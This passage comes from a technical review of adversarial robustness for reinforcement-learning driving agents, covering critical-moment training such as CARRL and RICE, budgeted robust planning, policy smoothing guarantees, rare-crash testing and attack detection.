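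HFRRL and CARRL differ in the amount of clean data as well as the timing of attacks. HFRRL's attacker has no budget, so it leaves few clean steps, and Wei and colleagues themselves attribute HFRRL's reckless driving to this shortage. CARRL may therefore perform better because it has more clean data, regardless of whether the attacks came at critical moments.

A better comparison would use the same budget of five but choose the attacked steps at random. The driver would then have as much clean data as CARRL, without any focus on critical moments. Another option is to attack every step of one episode in six, which also attacks a sixth of all steps. Wei and colleagues report neither comparison, so their results support training on a mixture of clean and attacked steps more strongly than they support careful timing.

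### Other possible explanations

Without an attack, CARRL drove 15% slower than PPO and 13% slower than FNI-RL, the next slowest. Wei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in favour of caution. At the maximum braking of 7.6 m/s², a car needs 11.1 metres to stop from PPO's speed and 7.9 metres from CARRL's, so part of CARRL's safety may come from driving more slowly. But a slower car also spends longer in the oncoming lane, where it is most exposed.

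Testing a soft actor-critic driver with a speed limit of about 11 m/s and no adversarial training would help separate the effect of speed from that of training. CARRL's low speed could also be a side effect of oversampling, as in the earlier safe-gap example.

The experiments do not test CARRL's components separately either. HFRRL changes the attacker, but no version removes the separate buffers, the consistency constraint or the attacker's separate updates, so the constraint alone might account for much of the result. Training the same driver with and without each component would show how much each contributes.

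The comparison also omits IGCARL, although the same group published it three months earlier and the CARRL paper cites it. IGCARL would be a strong baseline, since *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that its undisturbed speed is 1.6 m/s higher than CARRL's.

The figures in the two papers are hard to combine because the same baselines perform differently in each. Without an attack, DARRL's success rate was 98.5% in the IGCARL paper and 81.7% in the CARRL paper. Soft actor-critic's rate was also lower in the CARRL paper (89.2%, compared with 100%), but TD3's was higher (87.3%, compared with 74.4%). CARRL's advantage over DARRL may therefore be partly due to poor DARRL training runs. A fair comparison of CARRL and IGCARL would test both in the same simulator setup, under sparse and constant attacks.

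### Restarting from critical states

In a simulator, a defender can also put the agent directly in a dangerous situation. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early version from 2021, which looked for the crucial steps in lost episodes and tried a fixed number of random actions there. StateMask, a 2023 method, restarted training from the critical states it found. However, *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that restarting only from critical states can make an agent worse, and mixes these restarts with normal ones.

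RICE starts with a finished policy and trains a second network, called a mask, to find the steps that matter. At each step, the mask either lets the agent act (m = 0) or replaces its action with a random one (m = 1). The mask receives

R′ = R + α · m

where R is the agent's reward at that step and α is a small bonus. It learns to replace actions wherever doing so costs less than α on average. The steps at which it still lets the agent act are the critical ones.

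This measure resembles the criticality C(s) defined earlier, but it compares the agent's action with a random one, while an attacker would choose the worst. Suppose one action in fifty causes a crash and the others are harmless. A random action is safe 98% of the time, so the mask may treat the step as unimportant, but an attacker who can induce the harmful action could cause a crash there. The mask also measures lost reward, which for a car may depend mostly on speed rather than safety.

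Once the mask is ready, training continues with PPO. With probability p, RICE first runs the agent through an episode, selects the most critical state and resets the simulator to it. Otherwise, it starts from the normal beginning. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

bonus = λ · ‖ f(s′) − f̂(s′) ‖²

Here s′ is the next state, f is a network with fixed random weights, and f̂ is a network trained to predict the output of f. The prediction is poor in states the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus is largest in those states and shrinks as the agent visits them more often.

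Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on eight tasks, and the table gives the final reward on three of them. In the driving task, a simulated car in MetaDrive has to cross a stream of traffic and reach its destination. In the network task, an agent defends a computer network against an intruder, and the best possible reward is close to zero.

| Training after the original policy | Driving | Network defence | Hopping robot |
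|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.30 | −23.64 | 3,559 |
| More ordinary PPO training | 13.37 | −23.58 | 3,639 |
| Restarts from critical states only | 7.62 | −26.98 | 3,652 |
| Normal starts mixed with random past states | 11.72 | −25.94 | 3,649 |
| Normal starts mixed with critical states (RICE) | 17.03 | −20.02 | 3,664 |

In driving, restarting only from critical states left the agent worse than before, while RICE raised its reward by 65%. With the rest of the method unchanged, restarting from random past states helped less than restarting from critical ones, so the choice of states matters. The driving results varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 3.10 for ordinary training and 1.65 for RICE. On the hopping robot, all methods ended within 1% of each other.

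The version that restarts only from critical states also lacks the bonus for unfamiliar states, so these results do not show how much mixing alone contributes. A case study separates the two effects using an agent that modifies malicious programs to get them past a detector, a task security researchers use to test detection software. The original agent succeeded in 33.8% of 500 tests.

After retraining only from critical states, the agent succeeded in 50.8% of tests that started from such states but only 36.2% of tests that started normally. It had learned to rely almost entirely on changing the program's timestamp, which it did in 4,728 of its 4,790 actions. Mixing in normal starts raised the success rate to 58.4%, and adding the bonus raised it to 68.2%. Similarly, a driving agent that practised only the middle of a left turn might get better at crossing the junction but worse at approaching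 it.

Across the tasks, starting between a quarter and half of the episodes from critical states worked best, and Cheng and colleagues used a quarter for driving. They also prove an upper bound on how far the retrained policy can fall short of the best possible one. With η for the improvement still available at a typical step, the last line of the proof amounts to

shortfall ≤ η / ( p · (1 − γ)² ) · max over s of d*(s) / d(s)

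where d*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s, and d(s) is how often the selection of critical states produces it. The bound is tighter if the restarts cover the states that the best policy needs.

The bound is tightest at p = 1, where every episode starts from a critical state, but that setting did poorly in the experiments. The bound is tightest there because the proof discards the contribution of normal starts. It therefore supports choosing good states but does not explain why mixing them with normal starts helps. The bound is also very loose, because its factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

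RICE needs a simulator that it can reset to any state, which is realistic during development but not for a car on a real road. RICE also needs a policy that already reaches useful states. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build momentum to climb a hill, an agent was still stuck near its starting point after a million steps. The mask then found nothing useful, and RICE worked no better than the exploration bonus alone.

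RICE has no attacker, so its results show that practice at critical states can improve ordinary performance, not that it protects against false observations. But restarts could address a weakness of oversampling, which reuses the same few attacks. In the earlier example, only 330 of 33,000 episodes contained an attack. A defender could collect 330 attacks in as many short episodes by restarting just before the crossing with the attacker switched on. Each restart from the same state could also use a different perturbation and let the driver try a different response. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues combined restarts with attacks in this way.

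### Which moments are worth practising?

Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent may already have learned the best action for a critical state, in which case restarting there wastes time. They suggest filtering out such states by checking whether the policy is still changing or its value estimates are still wrong.

Some later driving research selects training situations by what the driver can still learn. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates dangerous traffic scenarios that a driver can still resolve and chooses among them based on the driver's estimated current ability. Ordinary adversarial training needed more than 950,000 steps to reach the safety target. The new method needed 59% as many steps and ended with a crash rate 26% lower in relative terms. The danger in these scenarios comes from the traffic, not from false observations.

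An expert can also identify the critical moments. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert intervenes in dangerous situations, and the corrections become training data. The training set contains 400 scenarios based on recorded traffic, and the test set contains another 100. In four example cases, a "fear signal" rose sharply as the car entered a dangerous interaction. If such a signal relies on the same observations as the policy, an attacker could suppress it by making a dangerous gap look safe.

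Other successors use critical states without restarting from them. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends StateMask to groups of agents, which share where they have already tried random actions so that the others can explore elsewhere. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes UTILITY, a method that detects an agent's mistakes and corrects them by adjusting the reward and adding constraints.

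*CARL* (2025) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, by training them only on actions taken in critical states. Measuring criticality directly would require many trial runs, so the method uses entropy as a proxy. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its probability over several actions. This is almost the reverse of Lin and colleagues' test, in which the attacker strikes when the agent has a strong preference.

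In the earlier example of a car with seven steering angles, the policy's entropy is 0.33 on the straight road and 1.35 at the bend. An entropy test would therefore select the bend, where a mistake is more dangerous, while the preference gap selected the straight. But in Pong, an entropy test would skip the critical step just before the ball arrives, because the agent strongly prefers one action there.

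Steps with high entropy, where the agent is unsure what to do, are useful for ordinary training. An attacker can also exploit steps where the agent is confident and correct, if a false observation can change its action. *Critical-State RL* (2026), also about language-model agents, counts a state as critical only if it leaves room for improvement and its outcome can be measured within a few turns. For a driving agent, that room for improvement would have to be measured under attack, because an agent that brakes perfectly on true observations may still accelerate on false ones.

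## Guarantees and tests when the attacker chooses the moment

A driving agent trained on its critical moments may still fail against an attacker that nobody has built yet. Testing can't rule this out, because it only measures how the agent performs against the attackers in the test. A guarantee is a proof that covers every attacker within stated limits. Researchers have proved such guarantees for attackers who choose their moment, but the proofs need either strong assumptions or added noise that makes the agent perform worse.

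### Planning for a limited number of deviations

A planner who knows a task's states, actions, rewards and probabilities can calculate the best policy instead of learning it by trial and error. Robust planning allows for errors in the rewards and probabilities. Most methods assume that these may take their worst values in every state at once, much as training under constant attack assumes interference at every step. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, considered this too pessimistic and limited the number of errors instead. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lists their model among a few special classes that don't make the usual assumption that errors in different states are unrelated.

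Each state in the model has normal rewards and transition probabilities, plus a set of alternatives. An opponent, whom Mannor and colleagues call Nature, may switch to an alternative on at most D steps of an episode. Let V(t, s, d) be the total reward that the planner can guarantee from step t onwards, in state s, when Nature has d deviations left:

V(t, s, d) = max over a, of min( N(a), W(a) )

N(a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(t+1, s′, d) ], with the normal numbers

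W(a) = r′(s, a) + E′[ V(t+1, s′, d − 1) ], with the worst alternative

For each action, Nature either leaves the numbers unchanged and keeps all d deviations, or deviates now and has d − 1 left. The planner picks the action with the best result. Once d reaches zero, only N(a) remains. The calculation works backwards from the last step, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the budget. Like the earlier recursion for Qₖ, this one counts the remaining attacks, but it finds the best policy instead of evaluating a given one.

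Suppose a car drives for ten steps. Driving fast earns 1 point per step, or −1 if an attacker interferes at that step. Driving slowly always earns 0.5 per step. The table shows what the two fixed plans earn if the attacker uses its whole budget.

| Attack budget | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 (constant attack) | −10 | 5 |

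Fast driving has the better guarantee for budgets of up to two attacks, and slow driving has the better guarantee for three or more. The right amount of caution therefore depends on the budget the planner assumes. A planner who prepares for constant attack earns 5 points instead of a possible 8 if only one attack comes, while one who prepares for a single attack earns nothing if five come.

The recursion guarantees 8, 6 and 5 points for budgets of one, two and three attacks, the same as the better fixed plan in each case. The car drives fast only while the number of steps left is more than four times the number of attacks left. With a budget of three, it starts slowly because it has ten steps left and would need more than twelve to drive fast. If the attacker wastes an attack on the first slow step, the car speeds up, because it has nine steps left and two attacks require only more than eight.

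The recursion does not account for clean performance. With a budget of two and no attack, the car drives fast for two steps, then slows down because the eight remaining steps are not more than four times the budget. It finishes with 2 + 4 = 6 points. Always driving fast would earn 10 without an attack and has the same guarantee of 6. A defender who cares about ordinary driving should therefore pick the plan with the best clean performance among those with an acceptable guarantee.

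In the example so far, an attack does equal harm at every step, so no moment is critical. Suppose instead that the sixth step is a junction, where an attack on a fast car takes away 20 points instead of 2. With a budget of one attack, always driving fast guarantees only −10 points and always driving slowly guarantees 5. Slowing down only at the junction earns 9.5 without an attack and at least 7.5 with one. The recursion finds this plan's guarantee without anyone marking the junction as critical, because the point values already include the greater harm there.

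### Choosing the budget, and noticing the attacks

For random faults, Mannor and colleagues derive a budget from the fault rate. If each step deviates independently and m is the expected number of deviations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is no more than

m + (L / 3) · ( 1 + √(1 + 18m / L) ), where L = ln(1/δ)

For ten steps with a 10% fault rate, m is 1, and the formula gives a limit of 4.6 at 95% confidence, so a budget of four is enough. An exact calculation gives three. Either budget makes the car drive slowly, although a fast car would earn 8 points on average under these random faults, so protecting against the unlucky 5% of episodes sacrifices considerable average reward. The formula does not apply to a deliberate attacker, whose strikes are not independent, so the budget for one remains a judgement about its access and need for stealth.

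Mannor and colleagues tried the method on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days and has occasional rushes of customers. With a budget close to the expected number of rushes, the method did about as well as planning with the true frequency of rushes. Planning for no rushes and planning for one every day both did worse.

The recursion depends on how many deviations have already happened. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who can see a storm when it comes, but a driver usually cannot tell that an observation was false. The planner can model a false observation as a change in the effect of an action, so that the driver chooses to brake and the result is the same as if it had accelerated. If the change is small, though, the driver may never be able to count that attack against the budget.

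Mannor and colleagues also study a version in which the planner never learns about the deviations and Nature chooses the affected states in advance. This version is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It can be solved efficiently if only the rewards can deviate. The efficient recursion does not cover a hidden attack on a driver, in which the attacker can react to events and the driver does not know that anything has happened.

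The tractable version with uncertain rewards also depends on letting the planner act at random. Suppose two actions each earn 1 point, but Nature may reduce one of the rewards to zero. Choosing between them by coin toss guarantees half a point on average, while always choosing the same action guarantees nothing. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) point out that acting at random makes a self-driving car hard for pedestrians to predict and hard to certify. They prove that finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard even with two periods and a single uncertain reward.

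All these methods also need a complete list of states and their probabilities, which doesn't exist for a left turn with 26 continuous inputs. The recursion is therefore more useful as a standard for small examples than as a way to certify a neural network.

### A guarantee from random noise

Policy smoothing gives a guarantee for a network without any model of the task. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, separately for every input and every step. The attacker has one allowance for the whole episode:

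√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖² ) ≤ B

where ‖δₜ‖² is the sum of the squared changes at step t. The attacker may spread the allowance over the episode or spend it all on one critical moment, and may use everything that has happened so far to decide.

Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds with the noise but without an attack. Success can be any outcome that an episode either has or lacks, such as finishing without a collision. Kumar and colleagues prove that

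probability of success under attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The simplest case is one input at one step. The attacker can shift the centre of the bell curve by B but cannot remove the noise, so the shifted and unshifted curves overlap. In the worst case, the agent fails whenever the noisy input is above some cutoff. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the cutoff lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the centre. Shifting the centre up by B brings it B/σ standard deviations closer to the cutoff, which gives the formula.

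Kumar and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees how the noise turned out at earlier steps and adapts can do no more damage, in the worst case, than one who uses the whole allowance on one input at the first step. Because the noise is equally wide in every direction, only the total size of the shift matters, so the guarantee does not depend on when the attack happens.

| Success without attack | Guaranteed at B = σ | Guaranteed at B = 2σ | Guaranteed at B = 3σ |
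|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

The guarantee is strong only if the noise is about as large as the attack's total size over the episode. In the left turn, an attacker who changes all 26 inputs by 0.05 on three steps makes a change of total size √78 · 0.05 = 0.44. To guarantee 90% success for a driver that succeeds 99% of the time without an attack, σ would have to be 0.42. For inputs scaled from 0 to 1, noise of that size hides most of the information. For example, a speed with a maximum of 15 m/s would typically be wrong by about 6 m/s. A constant attack over thirty steps would require a σ of 1.34. Limiting the number of attacked steps therefore reduces the noise needed, but not enough for this driver.

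More noise can weaken the guarantee, because it also lowers p. Suppose B is 0.4, and doubling σ from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces success without an attack from 99% to 90%. The guarantee falls slightly, from 63% to 61%, and the agent fails ten times as often when nobody attacks it.

### How the guarantees hold up in practice

Earlier methods tried to prove that an attack could not change the agent's action at any step. Kumar and colleagues note that such a proof gives no useful bound on the total reward if it fails at even one step. Policy smoothing allows some actions to change, as long as the episode still ends well. In Pong, for instance, a wrong movement while the ball is far away need not invalidate the guarantee.

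They tested smoothed agents on the Atari games Pong and Freeway and on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. To estimate the bounds, they ran each agent for 10,000 episodes without an attacker. In Pong and the pole task, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack. The attack used its allowance only at steps where it could greatly reduce the agent's estimated reward.

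The Pong result holds for a game that ends after one point, which takes about 100 steps. In a full game, played to 21 points, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. The formula has to cover tasks in which one perturbation spoils all later rewards, but in Pong a lost point hardly affects the next one. To disrupt every point, an attacker needs an allowance that grows with the square root of the number of points, but the agent cannot tolerate correspondingly more noise. A long drive with many separate junctions would have the same problem.

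Kumar and colleagues also adapted their attack to the smoothed agents by averaging over 128 samples of noise, but it did far less damage than the guarantee allows. They could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak. An attacker can predict the agent's average response, but the agent acts on one random draw, which may differ. They also constructed an artificial task in which the guarantee equals the true worst case, so a tighter guarantee would need more information about the agent or the task.

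*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) uses the whole distribution of total rewards, which gave higher guaranteed rewards than Kumar and colleagues' method on the pole task and Freeway, although the advantage shrank as the noise grew. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) combines smoothing with a step that removes noise from the observation before the agent acts. It reports much higher guaranteed rewards than earlier smoothed agents, but rates the original method as only medium in clean performance. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends the guarantees from average reward to a measure that can give bad outcomes extra weight. This matters for a car because an average over many episodes can hide a few crashes.

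Mu and colleagues also give a guarantee for an attacker who may alter a limited number of actions, which is close to an attack budget. Their agent sometimes takes a random action on purpose, which limits how much an attacker can change the probability of a crash. Suppose the agent has two actions and takes its preferred one with probability 0.8. If an attacker reverses the preference at one step, the probability of either action changes by a factor of at most 0.8/0.2 = 4. Over three attacked steps the factor is at most 4³ = 64, so a crash rate of 0.1% without an attack can rise to at most 6.4%.

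In principle, the same calculation covers false observations of any size. If the agent acts only on its current observation, three false observations can directly change only three actions. But the protection comes from taking the wrong action on a fifth of all steps, which no car could do safely. If the agent deviated on only 1% of steps, the factor would be 99 for each attacked step and almost a million for three steps, making the guarantee useless for any realistic crash rate.

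### Testing a finished driver

For large networks, most evidence has to come from attacks. A guarantee gives a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and an attack gives an upper bound. If a driving agent is guaranteed to succeed at least 63% of the time and still succeeds 95% of the time under the strongest attack tried, its true worst-case rate lies between those figures. Without a guarantee, a test shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what the attackers achieved.

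The most important requirement is an adaptive attacker, meaning one trained or tuned against the finished driver. (Kumar and colleagues use "adaptive" differently, for an attacker who reacts to earlier steps within an episode.) An attacker left over from training may aim at weaknesses that the driver no longer has. The tester therefore freezes the driver's weights and trains new attackers from several random starts. A single attacker can be misleading, as Fan, Lei and Chang's results showed.

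The tester should report the strongest attacker's result, but measure it on new episodes, because the highest of several results tends to be too high. Suppose five attackers each cause collisions in exactly half of all episodes, and each gets a trial of 100 episodes. The highest of the five results will average about 56% by chance alone, while a second trial of that attacker will average 50%.

Tests should include attack budgets both smaller and larger than the one used in training. Larger budgets show whether the defence weakens gradually or collapses, and smaller ones show whether the driver depends on a particular pattern of attacks. Wei and colleagues varied the perturbation size and the traffic in this way, and would otherwise have missed the sharp rise in CARRL's collisions at the largest perturbation size.

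Testing with several budgets also helps check the test itself. As with perturbation size, the true worst-case collision rate can't fall as the budget rises. If the measured rate falls by more than chance would explain, the tester did not train the larger-budget attacker well enough.

Tests should report collisions and unfinished runs separately. A car that never moves has no collisions, and a success rate alone does not show whether the other episodes ended in a crash or ran out of time. CARRL's results under constant attack look very different depending on which of the two measures one reads. Tests should also report the driver's speed and success rate without an attack, because part of a low collision rate may come from slower driving.

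### How many episodes are enough?

A run of 500 episodes without a collision does not mean that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no collisions in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 500 episodes, p is about 0.6%, or one crash in 167 turns. To exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 episodes without a collision. Liu and Feng put the fatality rate of human drivers at about one per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

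Measuring a rare rate takes longer than excluding a high one. If the estimate comes from n episodes, its relative standard error is

√( (1 − p) / (n · p) )

which is about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means a million episodes. This is only one standard error, and a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% would need about 3.8 million.

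Ordinary sampling is enough while attacks still succeed often. At a collision rate of 4.4%, a test of 500 episodes has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and uncertainty about the attacker is usually much larger. Sample size becomes the main difficulty when crashes are rare, either because the defence works well even against the strongest known attacker or because the test has no attacker.

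### Making rare crashes common in a simulator

Accelerated sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose a crash occurs whenever, and only when, an oncoming car suddenly speeds up, which happens in 1 episode out of 10,000. The tester makes the car speed up in half of the episodes and weights each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand episodes then contain about 500 crashes, and the estimated crash rate is 500 · 0.0002/1,000 = 1 in 10,000. The relative standard error is about 3%, whereas ordinary sampling would need about a million episodes to get it down to 10%.

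In realistic traffic, the tester doesn't know in advance which events lead to a crash. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, learn this during the test. Their method estimates v(s), the probability of a crash from state s onwards, and adjusts how often each event occurs:

new probability = true probability · v(s′) / v(s)

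where s′ is the state that the event leads to, and v(s′) is 1 if that state is a crash. If the crash risk is 1% now and 5% after the oncoming car speeds up, the simulator makes that event five times as likely. With perfect estimates of v, every episode would end in a crash and every crash would have the same weight, equal to the true crash rate. One episode would then be enough. In practice, the estimates start out poor, and the method improves them as it goes.

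In a small grid world where the agent failed about 4 times in 1,000, the accelerated method needed an average of 552 episodes for a stable estimate, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling. Xu, Huang and colleagues then tested a car making an unprotected left turn at constant speed with one other vehicle present. The car crashed 1.70 times per million episodes, so ordinary sampling would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of observing at least one crash. The accelerated method's estimate stabilized after about 1,000 episodes, and three quarters of its sampled episodes ended in a crash.

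But that estimate was not accurate. Over five random starts, the typical error was 3.07 crashes per million, which is larger than the true rate. Guessing zero every time would have given an error of 1.70. With this method, a tester could tell that the rate was a few in a million rather than a few in a thousand, which is useful, but could not compare two drivers with rates of one and two in a million. In a simulated moon landing that failed 1.3 times in 1,000, the method's error was about three times that of ordinary sampling.

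A more dangerous error is to miss some of the ways a crash can happen. One method that Xu, Huang and colleagues used for comparison produced even more crashes in the left turn, yet it estimated a rate close to zero in an easier version where the true rate was 6.3%. They suspect it concentrated on a few kinds of crash and missed the rest. A high number of simulated crashes is therefore not evidence that the estimated rate is right.

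Accelerated sampling also requires the probability of each event in normal traffic. A deliberate attacker does not strike with a known probability, and Xu, Huang and colleagues distinguish their aim of measuring natural failure rates from the search for a worst case. A tester can combine the two by training the strongest attacker available and then keeping it fixed. Only the traffic is then random, so accelerated sampling can estimate how often this attacker causes a crash. If someone later trains a stronger attacker, the tester has to repeat the estimate.

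## Does focused defence beat uniform caution?

Wei and colleagues justify CARRL with an argument that could apply to many tasks besides the left turn. They write that focused training "concentrates defensive capacity where failures actually occur", whereas uniform training makes the agent needlessly cautious elsewhere. Their experiments compare finished drivers and do not test the steps of this argument separately. It needs four premises:

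1. Serious failures come from a few moments.
2. The defender can recognise those moments.
3. Protecting the other moments costs performance and prevents little harm.
4. An attacker cannot do as much harm at the moments left less guarded.

The argument for focused defence is most convincing when the attacker can strike only a few times and one moment is far more dangerous than the rest. Its weakest part is the assumption that a defender has a fixed amount of protection to divide among moments.

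### Do serious failures come from a few moments?

In the left turn, attackers who struck about three times per episode caused most of the undefended drivers to crash. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, offer separate evidence from agents that nobody attacked. They measure the criticality of step t by how much reward the agent would lose if it took n random actions from there and then returned to its policy:

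c(t, n) = E[ reward under the policy ] − E[ reward with n random actions from step t ]

The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before the resulting loss is likely to exceed a chosen tolerance. In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses came at the 5% of steps with the smallest margins. If margins were unrelated to losses, about 5% of the losses would have come at those steps.

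However, the result depends on the agent. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter account of the method, uses a related measure. It reports that 47% of losses came at the steps ranked most critical for the same kind of agent, but only 22% for one trained with a different algorithm. Most losses therefore came at other steps. In some of these cases, the decision that mattered may have come earlier, while the ship could still escape.

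A slow attack can cause a serious failure through many small errors. Suppose false observations raise the car's action by 0.1, on its scale from −1 to 1, throughout the four seconds before the junction. The extra acceleration is 0.76 m/s², so the car gains 3 m/s and ends up 6 metres further forward than it would otherwise be. At 13 m/s, a car covers that distance in about half a second, which can decide whether it hits an oncoming car. IGCARL's consistency constraint, which caps the average squared change in the action at 0.01, permits a shift of exactly this size at every step.

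A measure that scores each step separately can miss an attack spread over many steps. If each of twenty steps raises the chance of a crash by 0.04, the total rise is 0.8. A defender who guards only the steps with a criticality above 0.1 would guard none of them. IGCARL's attacker, which learns from whole episodes, could produce a sequence like this.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, give a bound on how much harm can build up. Their attacker controls another agent in the same environment, such as the victim's opponent in a wrestling match, on a random share q of the steps. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the victim's expected total changes by at most

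2q / (1 − γ)²

The victim can earn at most 1/(1 − γ), so the bound allows for a total loss once q reaches (1 − γ)/2. That is 5% of the steps when γ is 0.9 and 0.5% when γ is 0.99. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a longer horizon lets the attacker do more harm. They also warn that the bound may be loose, so small errors could add up, but the bound doesn't show that they do.

A slow attack needs continued interference, because a true observation lets the driver correct its speed. An attacker limited to three or five steps can't keep interfering, so the claim that failures come from a few moments is almost true by definition in that case. The claim is much less certain when the attacker has lasting access to the sensors, especially on a long drive where errors have time to accumulate.

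### Can the defender recognise those moments?

During development, a defender can measure criticality by simulation. Grushin and colleagues run an episode up to step t and record the reward the agent earns from there. They then return to step t many times, substitute random actions and average the loss in reward. To save time, they stop each run after h steps, which omits about γʰ of the total, where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.99, keeping the omitted share below 1% takes 459 steps per run, so the method is far too slow to use in a moving car.

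During operation, the preference gap that Lin and colleagues used to time attacks serves as a quick substitute for true criticality. A table built beforehand lists the range of true criticality usually found at each value of the gap. If a small gap sometimes accompanies a large loss, the table lists a smaller safety margin. The gap can therefore give usable warnings even if it is a poor guide to criticality, but more of them will be false.

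Grushin and colleagues also criticise the usual test of such measures, in which researchers interfere with the agent at the highest-ranked steps and check how far the reward falls. This test exposes steps wrongly ranked as critical, but it tends to ignore critical steps that the measure has missed. Suppose an episode has ten critical steps and a measure identifies only three of them. An attacker who can strike three times can do full damage using that list, so the measure passes the test, but a defender who relies on it leaves the other seven unprotected.

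Recognising critical moments during deployment is also difficult because it relies on observations that the attacker may have falsified. *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, presents the Optimism Induction Attack, which is designed to exploit this. The attack makes a hazardous situation seem safe to the agent, which then acts with too much confidence. It significantly impaired a simulated cruise control system meant to keep a safe distance from the car ahead.

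### Detecting the attack instead

A defender could instead look for signs of the attack itself and change the car's behaviour only when they appear. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built a detector for a simulated motorway car that chooses among five actions, such as braking or changing lanes. The detector monitors the activity inside the policy's network and raises an alarm when it differs too much from the activity seen in undisturbed driving.

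They fitted eleven versions of the detector to 500 undisturbed steps. They then tested each on another 1,000 undisturbed steps and 1,000 steps from each of three attacks, which forced the car to brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. Most versions separated attacked steps from undisturbed ones almost perfectly when the perturbations were largest.

To measure crashes, Pintor and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of undisturbed steps would raise an alarm. They ended the episode at the first alarm, as if the car had pulled into the emergency lane, and found that this prevented the crashes. But an episode could last 40 steps, and if false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

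1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5%

Nearly every undisturbed drive would then end early. An alarm that went off at random on 10% of steps would also prevent many crashes. False alarms probably cluster in unusual traffic, so the real share of interrupted drives would be lower, but the paper does not report it. The near-perfect separation suggests that a stricter threshold would have worked against large perturbations.

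Even a strict threshold produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The next table is for left turns of 30 steps. It assumes that one episode in a thousand contains an attack on three steps, that the detector catches all three, and that false alarms are independent.

| False alarms per undisturbed step | Undisturbed episodes with an alarm | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 0.1% |
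| 1% | 26% | just under 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 50% |

A thousand episodes contain 30,000 steps, of which three are attacked. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector raises about 300 false alarms and three true ones. The rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be true. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer intrusions, because they are rare compared with normal activity.

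The detector would do better if it ran only at critical moments. If three steps per episode are critical and the attacker strikes only there, a 1% false alarm rate disturbs 3% of episodes instead of 26%, and about 9% of alarms are true. Focused defence has this advantage only if the defender already knows which steps are critical.

A careful attacker can also leave fewer signs. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues compared two attackers in simulated wrestling that won equally often. One controlled the victim's opponent at every step, while the other had only a 20% chance of controlling it at each step. The second attacker changed the victim's usual experience much less, so a detector of unusual situations would have less evidence of an attack.

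### A backup controller that reacts to danger

A backup controller does not need to know whether an attack is under way. It checks whether the policy's next action is dangerous, and corrects it if so. One common design uses a control barrier function, which gives each state a safety score h that is positive while the state is safe. The controller allows only actions that keep the score from falling too fast:

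h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(sₜ), with κ between 0 and 1

Suppose h is the distance to the car ahead minus the distance needed to stop. If κ is 0.2 and h is 20 metres, h may fall by at most 4 metres in the next step. If h is 2 metres, it may fall by at most 0.4 metres. The rule therefore has little effect on an open road and becomes strict when another vehicle is close.

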